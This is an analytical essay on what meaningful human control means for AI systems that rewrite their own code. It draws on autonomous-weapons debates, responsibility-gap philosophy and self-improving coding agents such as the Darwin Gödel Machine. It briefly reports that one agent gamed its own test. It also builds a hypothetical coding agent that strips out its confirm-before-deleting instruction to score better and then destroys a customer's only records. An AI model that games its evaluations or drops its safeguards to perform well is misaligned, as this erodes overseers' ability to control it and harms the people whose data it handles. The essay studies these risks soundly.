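# What counts as meaningful human control over systems that modify their own code

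## What a self-modifying system changes, and why control becomes a question

Meaningful human control over a machine is control good enough to ground safety and moral responsibility. People use the phrase to distinguish it from weaker arrangements that are also called control, such as a person watching a console or pressing a button when prompted. The phrase comes from the 2010s debate about autonomous weapons, and philosophers have since extended it to self-driving cars and other machines that act without step-by-step instruction.

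A self-modifying system changes the code, parameters, learning procedure or objective that governs its later behaviour. This complicates the idea of control, because a person with good control over the current version may have little over the version that replaces it. An engineer who can read the current code, switch it off and answer for what it does may not be able to do the same for code the system writes later.

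### Where the phrase came from

The British government told parliament in 2013 that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons law, compared that promise with a Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. The two statements were compatible because "human control" covered any weapon for which a human had ever set mission parameters. Nobody envisages a weapon that fails this test, and Article 36 called it clearly insufficient. The group asked instead for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, and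 must answer for the outcome, and a human operator must start the attack by a positive action.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly through the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credited Article 36 with the term. It explained that "meaningful" drew attention to the quality of the control, whereas the older talk of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" was vague. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a definition, the phrase only moves the argument to what "meaningful" means. They also pointed out that control need not be direct. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, but in their view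 still has meaningful control.

A person can be present in a process without meaningfully controlling it. Article 36 (2016) gave the example of a human who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications without being clearly aware of what is going on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explained why this falls short. A person can have power over some parts of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or can lack the information or options to do anything useful. Even someone whose actions make a large causal difference may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming such a person would be unfair and hard to sustain in court. If nobody else meets these conditions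 either, there is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

Article 36 argued that control weakens the longer a weapon operates on its own, since people move in and out of the area and the commander's intention may change. Both reasons concern changes outside the weapon and assume that the weapon itself stays the same throughout the mission. That assumption no longer holds when a weapon can modify its own code. UNIDIR also noted that people left open what "meaningful human control" should apply to, and its candidates were the weapon system, its critical functions and the individual attack. For a system that rewrites itself, the candidates also include the process that produces the next version and the standard for judging whether a version is better.

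### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Saying that a system "modifies itself" leaves open what it modifies. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers a model that keeps the possibilities apart. It describes a system's organisation at time $t$ as

$$\mathcal{O}_t = (\Phi_t, M_t, N_t).$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the set of functional rules $R_0, \dots, R_k$, running from the most local operations up to abstract control structures. A rule in this sense is any structure that constrains a class of operations, so a neural network's weights qualify. $M_t$ is the set of modification mechanisms, the parts that can transform rules, and $N_t$ is the evaluation criterion, which selects or judges a transformation. A single change to rule $R_j$ then looks like this, with $W_t$ standing for the relevant state of the environment:

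$$R_j(t+1) = M_{i \to j}(t)\,\big(R_j(t), N_t, W_t\big).$$

In ordinary machine learning, the weights are the rules, the optimiser that adjusts them is the mechanism, and the loss function, which measures error, is the criterion.

Koch sorts systems into four regimes by the deepest part of them that changes. In the fixed regime the system's organisation never changes, however much the system acts, as in a program that follows a fixed table of transitions. In the local regime a lowest-level rule changes while the mechanism and the criterion stay the same, as when an optimiser updates weights. In the structural regime the system changes a control rule or a modification mechanism, which alters how it adapts as well as what it has learned. In the evaluative regime the criterion itself changes. Koch knows of no uncontroversial artificial example of this and treats it as a research hypothesis.

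An observer cannot identify the regime from behaviour alone, since any of the last three could produce a new output. Koch proposes a transfer test. After a local modification, the system should learn new tasks much as it did before, whereas a structural modification should change its learning profile across several tasks.

The depth of a change matters for control because errors in deeper changes affect more of the system. A bad change to a local rule impairs a skill, but one to the mechanism that revises rules can, as Koch notes, impair the system's ability to detect or correct later changes and to make the ones that would repair the damage.

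Modifications also differ in how they come about. A modification is blind if the system makes it without any internal representation of what it is changing, as in gradient descent, and reflexive if such a representation helps to cause the change, as when a person thinks about a strategy and revises it. This distinction is independent of depth. A deep change can be blind, and a system can hold a detailed description of itself that has no effect on anything. An engineer's ability to read the code does not show that the system represents it. Reflexive change is attractive to a human overseer because it may leave behind an account of what the change was for. But that account may be wrong, since on Koch's model a system's access to itself can be partial, compressed and inaccurate, as human introspection often is.

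### Where the system ends

Whether a change counts as *self*-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Koch's example is a language model that a company trains on human feedback. The model alone does not modify itself, because an external trainer modifies it. But if the system also includes the optimiser and whatever sets it running, the same training run may count as local self-modification. Koch insists that widening the boundary changes the object under study and does not make the original model a stronger self-modifier.

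Whether a system counts as self-modifying depends on where its boundary is drawn. For questions of control, the useful boundary encloses everything that runs without a human decision, because people still control what lies outside it. Suppose an automatic pipeline retrains a model every night and no one monitors it. If the boundary encloses only the model, the model does not modify itself, but that doesn't show that people control the changes, since no human decides anything in the pipeline either. If the boundary encloses an entire company, including its staff, every software update counts as self-modification and the term is no longer useful.

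### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. Practical systems cannot produce such proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and built a coding agent that edits its own source code.

The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. (Many recent papers call this a harness.) The first agent was deliberately simple: it had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. From there the procedure repeats a cycle:

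1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent's logs from its coding tests go into an analysis that proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test, at first on ten tasks and on more if it does well.
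5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

An agent with a low score can still enter the archive, but it is less likely to become a parent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents. The designers let low-scoring agents in because a search that builds only on the latest version gets stuck after a bad change.

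The agent could edit only its scaffold (its prompts, tools and workflow). Over the run, it developed finer-grained tools for viewing and editing files, and it began to make several attempts at a task and have another language model choose the best. The agent's own language model, the benchmark and the outer search (the archive and the selection of parents) stayed fixed. A later paper by some of the same researchers adds that the step generating each proposal was also fixed, hand-written code. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that would rewrite their own training scripts, but left that to future work.

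Koch places the Darwin Gödel Machine in the structural regime, with externally specified selection criteria. The change is structural because the agent improves its ability to edit code and uses that ability to make the next improvement. The boundary question comes up here too, because no single agent changes. A parent writes a child and then stays as it was in the archive. The lineage modifies itself, so approving one agent does not amount to approving its descendants.

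After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but the full-benchmark figure is the better guide because the search chose agents by their results on those 50 tasks. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications and never benefited from the improvements. Scores in that run rose early and then levelled off, which supports the claim that self-modification contributed something beyond plain search.

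These numbers come from language models of 2024 and early 2025 and are a poor guide to what coding agents can do now. Zhang and colleagues also tested a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the one the search had produced. Modifications selected with one model can therefore have a larger effect with another, and an overseer who had studied them only with the first model would not have seen that.

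The researchers ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the code changes and kept the full lineage for review. They reported no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents, although in a separate experiment one agent gamed the test meant to measure it.

### What the agents of 2026 can rewrite

Newer systems can modify more of themselves. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the work by whether it updates the model's parameters or the scaffold. They describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and parameter changes as slower but more lasting.

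Agents can now modify nearly all of their own scaffold. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent rewrites all the source code that runs it, including its system prompt, tools, context handling and execution control. One run uses GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. The base model stays frozen, as does a thin interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) also keeps the model fixed and stores the scaffold as a source-code repository, so modifications can be inspected before they are tested. According to the paper, this inspection does not establish what the new agent can do.

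Other designs let the system edit the mechanism that modifies it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by merging the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications into one editable program. The agents then gave themselves persistent memory and performance tracking. When the researchers moved an evolved agent to a new field, grading Olympiad-level mathematics, nearly all the benefit came from the part that writes modifications. This is good evidence that the system had improved how it improves itself. It is not evidence of runaway growth, which the researchers do not claim, because the models, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the selection of parent agents stayed fixed. Preliminary trials let the system work on parent selection too.

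*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system with explicit layers. A frozen model rewrites its scaffold and, one level up, the strategy it uses to rewrite the scaffold. The system cannot edit the code above these two levels, the reward signals, or the division of test data. The method improved results on several text-based games of moderate difficulty, but not on one that was too hard for the underlying model.

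Systems in this field no longer always keep the model frozen. *SIA* (2026) updates the scaffold and then the weights. In *Co-Harness* (2026), a critic model revises the scaffold, and the agent's own model is then trained on the work it does inside the revised scaffold. Whether that is self-modification depends on whether the critic falls inside the system's boundary. *Evo²* (2026) is a clearer case because it modifies the component that makes the modifications. A single model writes the scaffold edits and diagnoses their effects, and is then trained on the results.

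*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes a system that proposes, applies and validates its own modifications within a procedure designed by humans. This is a fair description of the current division of labour if "validates" means that the system runs the tests, a task people used to do. A system that also decided what the tests should be would control the criterion for accepting its own modifications, which researchers still set in *Hyperagents* and in Zhou's design.

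### Four candidate requirements

During its run, the Darwin Gödel Machine changed its own code so that a second language model picked the best of several attempted solutions. No person asked for this change, which raises the question of whether it was under meaningful human control.

One answer is responsiveness. On this account, a change was under control if the process that produced it would have gone differently had the relevant human reasons been different, and if some person is suitably connected to the result to answer for it. A second answer is understanding, which requires someone to grasp what the modified agent now does, and perhaps what it is likely to turn itself into. A third is intervention, the practical ability to halt the process and restore an earlier version. The last is authority, the recognised right to decide whether the modification may be made at all. A person can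 have this right without the technical ability to block the change or switch the system off, or the ability without the right.

When a machine stays the same, one competent operator can often satisfy all four conditions, which is perhaps why the weapons debate could use a single phrase for them. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers could already satisfy some without the others. They could stop the run and return to any archived agent whether or not they understood the latest one, and they had authorised the search as a whole without deciding on this particular change.

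## Control as responsiveness to human reasons and traceable responsibility

On one influential theory, the researchers who ran the Darwin Gödel Machine may have controlled its modifications without choosing each one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can have meaningful control over a machine that acts with no operator present, and they set two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to human reasons and the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both what the machine can do and that others may hold them responsible for its behaviour.

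### Guidance control

The theory draws on an older debate about how anyone can be responsible for an action that has prior causes. Libertarians about free will think responsibility requires a power to escape those causes. Sceptics think nobody has such a power, so nobody is responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided they are the right kind of causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism for a practical reason, without claiming to settle the debate. If responsibility rested on a power that only humans have, it might disappear whenever a person handed a decision to a machine.

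They base their account of the right kind of cause on guidance control, a concept from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that led to it, meaning whatever process produced the decision, is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is responsive if, across a broad enough range of circumstances, it lets the person recognise strong reasons and act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and agree that he ought to go out, but the phobia keeps him indoors. People excuse him because he recognises the reason but cannot act on it.

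Describing how a mechanism would act in other circumstances is only a way of describing the mechanism as it is. A mechanism can be responsive to a reason that never comes up, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A machine with a spotless record may also be unresponsive to a reason it has never encountered.

Responsiveness to reasons is not enough for control, because a brainwashed person may respond well to reasons that are somebody else's. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, a person must also own the mechanism that produces their decisions. To do so, they have to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it, and they have to base both beliefs on evidence. Ownership does not seem to require predicting the result, since someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random and cannot blame it for the result.

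Fischer and Ravizza were writing about mechanisms within a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of a mechanism to include the machines and institutions through which people act. A weapon, its software, its crew and the procedures for its use then count as one mechanism, and we can ask whether that whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether anyone owns it.

### The tracking condition

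Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means to respond to a reason. Suppose a viewer is watching the Wimbledon final and leaves the room when Federer is close to beating Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to last year's final between the same players. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serve at match point, turns off the television and concludes that he has won this year's final. Play resumes later and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and had good grounds, but it isn't knowledge.

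For a person to know a proposition $P$, according to Nozick, $P$ must be true, the person must believe it, and two conditionals must hold:

$$\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B(P).$$

Here $B(P)$ means that the person believes $P$, and the boxed arrow means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The left-hand conditional is that the person would not believe $P$ if it were false, and the right-hand one is that the person would believe $P$ if it were true, even if other circumstances were somewhat different. A belief that satisfies both conditionals tracks the truth. The viewer's belief fails the left-hand one, because he would have believed that Federer won even if Nadal had come back to win.

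A weapon system can track facts, for example by reporting children at the target only if they are there. For meaningful human control, it must also track reasons. It would act differently if the commander's moral reasons were different, and it would adjust if the facts changed in a way that gave the commander new reasons. The condition states that a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate the person from the effect. "Demonstrably" means that someone must be able to show that the system is responsive.

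Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the condition with a classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It labelled new pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to distinguish wolves from huskies across a great variety of backgrounds. Testing it on more pictures like the original ones could not have exposed the fault.

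Probabilistic systems can satisfy the condition without being perfect, and people have to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose. They can also make the condition easier to satisfy by changing the system's surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still track the relevant reasons on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. They may be a designer's or a legislator's, and the system need not always follow its operator. The reasons also do not have to be good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because the attack will give her an advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons and to the facts she wants it to respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore accept that it satisfies the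 tracking condition, and the commander is guilty of the attack.

That verdict makes the condition easier to meet than its wording suggests. Almost any working tool responds to the reasons of the person using it, so whether a system meets the condition depends largely on which reasons count as "relevant", and that is a moral judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people could agree on every technical fact about a system and still disagree about whether it meets the condition.

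### The tracing condition

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of a responsible choice. People blame him anyway because he chose to drink knowing he would drive, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. Philosophers usually apply this idea to one person's earlier and later acts, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to many people whose acts are connected through machines.

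One example is an airliner with a collision-avoidance system, to which pilots normally defer in a split-second emergency. A pilot who never checked whether the aircraft would let him do what he ought to do may be responsible for a later collision, even if he could no longer prevent it by then. But he depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of what he knows about the aircraft. If they did their work badly, responsibility traces to them. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that users can check.

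The tracing condition requires at least one human, among those who design or use the system, of whom two things are true:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system is capable of and what its use may do in the world.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may justifiably react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

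Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control a machine from a distance in space and time, without being present when it acts. Critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro had insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Roorda replied that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control without such a person, because they will deploy a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that existing procedures achieve this control. Even if the rules require it, a general may not have the necessary knowledge, which includes how well the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could deactivate it at once.

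Both parts of the condition must be true of the same person. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The organisation as a whole then has the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but no single person has both, so the condition fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to identify a culprit afterwards.

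### Whether learning machines leave a responsibility gap

Well before this account appeared, Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to trace responsibility to. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
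2. People control an ordinary machine because its maker specifies what it will do. The operating manual hands control to the operator, who can use it to predict the machine.
3. A learning machine changes the rules by which it acts while it is in use.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict what it will do in a particular situation, so neither has enough control to be responsible.
5. Since nobody else has that control, nobody is responsible.

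The manual can be implicit. Everyone knows how to use a candle, so a man who burns his house down with one in ordinary use is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. Matthias contrasts this with an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation, and that nobody could have predicted this behaviour.

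Step 4 is the weakest. Someone can foresee that errors of a certain kind will happen without being able to predict a particular one. Matthias describes errors as unavoidable in machines that learn by trial and error, and he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. A company that knows errors will come and installs the machine anyway is much like the person who tosses the coin. The argument therefore works best for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which are fewer than the harms that nobody foresaw in detail.

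Self-modification may create more responsibility gaps. In Matthias's example of an elevator that learns to reduce waiting times, the elevator's parameters change, but the procedure that changes them does not. Koch would call these local modifications. Matthias allows that the maker might be able to prove that the elevator will eventually settle on the shortest overall waiting time. That proof depends on a fixed modification mechanism and a fixed evaluation criterion, so it would no longer hold if the elevator could rewrite either of them. The maker, who already cannot reliably predict what the elevator will do on a given afternoon, would then also be unable to reliably predict where its learning will lead.

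Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Matthias identified only one gap out of at least four:

- Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing. A gap opens when everyone involved in, say, an avoidable road crash has a legitimate excuse, because no individual could have predicted or prevented it.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to others. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient why she made a diagnosis.
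- Public accountability is the same duty when public officials owe the explanation to citizens. It suffers when a government leaves decisions to private software whose developers are hard to scrutinise.
- Active responsibility is the duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm. Engineers who attend only to technical benefits may be unaware of it or have no motive to fulfil it.

Some of these gaps are much older than learning machines. A large bureaucracy can spread a decision across so many people that none of them is to blame, and adding AI makes this worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both the "fatalism" of treating the gap as new and insoluble and the "solutionism" of expecting one technical or legal device to close it. If the law made the developer of a self-modifying agent pay for all damage regardless of fault, victims would be compensated, but there might still be nobody who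 could explain why the agent did what it did.

Other philosophers doubt that there is much of a gap to close. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call them deflationists and object that they underestimate how far AI changes the conditions for blame. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* is more optimistic than most of this literature and challenges those who worry about the gap. Matthias gives some support for optimism when he notes in his own paper that if a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm through no one's fault, society simply bears the loss. But a company that could count on the same leniency for its software would have less reason to make the software safe, which is one of the harms Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect from gaps in culpability.

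*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A division like this is useful for self-modifying systems because better records would help an organisation find out who is responsible for a modification, but would do little if nobody is.

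### Which reasons, and whose

"Meaningful human control" can refer to control by different people over different things. The designers of a coding agent control the tests, its operator controls the tasks, and a government can forbid certain uses. A customer whose data the agent handles may control none of these. So the claim that an agent is under human control is incomplete unless it specifies who controls what.

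Whether a system tracks human reasons also depends on what counts as a reason. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that tracking should concern only normative reasons, which people really have, and not motivating reasons, which move them to act. If an engineer orders an agent to delete a folder because she wrongly believes there is a backup, her belief gives her a motivating reason to delete it. But the missing backup is a normative reason to keep it, even if she doesn't know it is missing.

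Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. The problem is worse for a self-modifying system that follows people's normative reasons against their instructions, because it relies on its own assessment of those reasons, and a modification may have changed how it makes that assessment. But a system that follows only instructions will repeat its users' mistakes. In the case of the folder, the agent could avoid both problems by telling the engineer that the backup is missing.

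If a reason counts equally for everyone, as all moral reasons do in classical utilitarianism, then a machine's response to it does not show who controls the machine. On such a view, tracking cannot identify the responsible person, so only tracing can.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have tried to make tracking more usable by ordering reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. An intention to brake is "proximal", or close to the action, while a plan to get home safely is more "distal", or distant. They offer a simple rule for a car, which responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and follows the most proximal of the reasons that remain. In their example, Lucy wants to drive, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over, because her wish to drive now conflicts with her plan to arrive safely.

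Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle on one action. He draws on Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they also aren't equally good, so a coin toss would be inappropriate. Kozlovski's own example is an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all bear on the decision, and no calculation will produce the single best response. He objects that putting a "proximity value" on each reason would require a unit of measurement that may not exist.

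This complaint is only partly fair, because an ordering needs only relative positions, not units. A safety plan can lie further from the action than a wish to brake even if we can't say how much further. But the ordering gives no answer when two conflicting reasons are equally far from the action, as when two customers want incompatible things. Closeness to the action is also a poor guide to importance. So Kozlovski seems right that the ordering leaves many choices open, even if it does not have the fault he describes.

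Open choices also make responsibility harder to trace. Kozlovski describes Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of accredited software, not knowing that it is biased against Black women. Herbert can explain why he followed the software but not why it ranked her low. Giving him the software's reasons might not be enough. If a meal planner recommends a banana over a pear "because it is creamy", it hasn't explained why creaminess outweighs the pear's own merits. Whoever answers for such a choice needs to know what trade-off the designers built in. An engineer who accepts a modification because the test score went up is in much the same position as Herbert.

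### A coding agent that stops asking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their conditions with weapons and cars in mind. The following hypothetical case extends their theory to a system that rewrites itself.

A company uses a coding agent to maintain its customers' databases. Version 0's scaffold includes an instruction to ask a person before deleting any data. The agent can rewrite its scaffold, and an automatic process adopts each new version that completes more test tasks than its parent in a fixed time. Nobody is there to answer questions during the tests, so an agent that stops to ask loses time. Version 5 saves up its questions and asks them together. Version 9 no longer asks about temporary files. Version 12 deletes whatever it classifies as redundant without asking, and one day this includes a customer's only copy of some records.

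The fact that version 12 doesn't ask is not enough to show that it fails the tracking condition. Asking is one way to find out what a customer has reason to keep, and an agent might find out just as reliably from a written retention policy. What counts is how its behaviour would vary. Let $r$ be a situation in which the customer has reason to keep a file and $r'$ one in which they have none, and let $a_n$ be what version $n$ does. Version $n$ tracks this reason if, over a wide enough range of files,

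$$a_n(r) = \text{keep} \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_n(r') = \text{delete}.$$

Version 0 passes as long as people answer its questions sensibly, but version 12 passes only if nobody wants the files it classifies as redundant. If the redundant files and the unwanted files were always the same in the tests, version 12 has the same fault as the wolf classifier, and its score could not have revealed the fault.

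The process that adopted version 12 also makes decisions, since it determines which version runs. It should respond to reasons about how the agent ought to behave in general. Tracking requires the process to adopt a different version when the managers' reasons change in a way that matters. If the managers had thought it essential that the agent ask before deleting, the process would still have adopted the same version, because no test measures whether the agent asks. The process was already unresponsive to this reason when version 0 was running and everything looked fine.

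If managers who cared about a question would have added a test for it, the larger system made up of the process and the managers does track their reasons. But this depends on the managers finding out that the tests ignore the question, and that has to be true of the actual company, not just of a more attentive one.

Tracking has to hold both for each version of the system and for the process that adopts new versions. Suppose version 12 reads retention policies well and never deletes anything a customer needs. If the process would have adopted a careless version just as readily, customers are safe only by luck, and the next version may be careless. Good tests for deletion would improve the process, but tests only sample an agent's behaviour, so a bad version will sometimes get through. A customer whose records that version deletes is not helped by the fact that the process would probably reject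 it on a second try.

Not every version the process creates needs to respond to human reasons. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept low-scoring agents in its archive, and an agent that runs only in an isolated environment can ignore human reasons there without much harm. But it can still write the code of a descendant that leaves that environment, so a version has to be checked for responsiveness before it starts to work on anything people care about.

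In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ordering, the user's request to free up space quickly is a proximal reason, and the company's policy of confirming deletions is a more distal one. The two conflict, so the agent should have stopped before the deletion. But the agent can stop for such a conflict only while something in the system still represents the policy. In version 0, that was a line in the scaffold, which the agent was free to rewrite.

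How often the agent should ask for approval is the kind of choice Kozlovski describes. If it asks forty times a day, people will start approving deletions without reading them, and if it hardly ever asks, they will lose data. Several policies between these extremes are reasonable, and none is clearly the best. Someone should choose one and be prepared to defend it. At this company, the policy instead resulted from a time limit in the tests that somebody had set for another purpose.

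Responsibility might still be traced to an earlier decision. Suppose one engineer wrote the tests and approved the process but never looked at version 12. She knew that the agent could delete data. She also knew, or could easily have worked out, that a search for speed would tend to remove any step that took time and earned no points. Like the driver who chose to drink, she did not foresee this particular loss but could foresee losses of this kind, so her responsibility traces back to the approval. Approving the process can therefore be enough for responsibility when the harm is of a foreseeable kind. If version 12 had caused a harm that nobody in her position could have anticipated, approval would not be enough, and Matthias's responsibility gap would remain.

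Her approval also becomes less informative over time, because it rested on her understanding of how the agent generates modifications and what the tests would catch. If version 40 rewrites the part of the agent that proposes modifications, she no longer understands how it generates them, even if the process has the same name and tests. It would make sense for an approval to expire when the modification mechanism changes or the agent gains a new ability to do damage, rather than on a fixed date. This leaves open how much she must understand to renew it.

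Customers also need an up-to-date manual, since theirs may still say that the agent asks before it deletes. On Matthias's account, the manual gives an operator control, so a customer who relies on an outdated one has not taken on responsibility for the deletion. To keep the manual accurate, someone at the company has to learn of each modification that changes how the agent treats customers' data, and a single approval at the start does not ensure this.

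In a larger company, two teams might share the engineer's work. The testing team knows that no test measures whether the agent asks for confirmation, but assumes that the product team handles safety. The product team accepts that it will answer to customers, but believes that the agent still asks for confirmation. The tracing condition fails even though both teams approved the process. To satisfy it, the company would need someone who both answers to customers and knows what the tests leave out.

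## Whether control requires understanding the system

The engineer who approved the database agent's update process will eventually have to renew her approval. The tracing condition requires her to understand what the agent can do, but "understand" could mean several things. She might know how the agent works inside, including why its language model produces a given output from a given input. She might know how the agent will behave under different conditions, for instance that it keeps any file a retention policy covers but becomes unreliable when two policies conflict. Or she might know what a particular modification changed and why, such as that version 9 stopped asking about temporary files because the questions took up time in the tests.

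A person can have one kind of understanding of a system without the others. Most drivers can predict their car well without knowing how the engine works. An engineer can have every weight of a language model on her disk and be unable to predict how it will respond to a new prompt. She can also know exactly which line of code a modification deleted without knowing how the agent will behave without it.

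### Guessing and consenting

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, treat understanding as part of control, arguing that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how a system reaches its decisions. If version 12 deletes files that customers want, and the engineer has to guess why, she might restore the old instruction to ask first when the fault is in how the agent decides that a file is redundant. Customers would then get a stream of questions about the wrong files.

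This claim is too strong for some interventions, since anyone can cut the power to a machine they don't understand. But knowing when to cut the power requires some idea of what the machine is about to do, and repairing the machine requires a better understanding of it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of Tesla software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The moon's shape and colour make that error easy to diagnose. When an error is subtler, engineers may have few options beyond retraining the system on different data and testing it again.

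Approval also depends on understanding, because people agree to a change as they understand it. If the engineer knows only that version 12 completes more tasks than its parent, she has agreed to a higher score, and it would be a stretch to say that she agreed to unconfirmed deletions. Similarly, a patient consenting to surgery should know what the surgeon will remove and what could go wrong, but doesn't need to know how the anaesthetic acts on nerve cells. Consent to a modification therefore requires knowing how it changes the agent's behaviour, but usually not how the agent works inside.

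### Medicines that work by unknown mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still use lithium without being sure why it stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argues against requiring explanations from medical AI. As Buijsman presents the argument, it makes little sense to hold machines to a higher standard than doctors, who have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its doctors can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests.

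A theory can also be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. They could explain what they were doing, but clinical trials eventually showed that their explanation was false.

This is a good argument against requiring knowledge of a system's internals. It doesn't show that people can do without understanding altogether, because a doctor who prescribes aspirin knows what it does, at what dose, and which patients should avoid it. London gives up knowledge of the mechanism and relies instead on well-tested knowledge of the effects.

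In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that favouring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference matters for design. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the more modest claim that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's functional understanding of a black box and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. On that view, explanations are valuable partly because they help people predict what the system will do.

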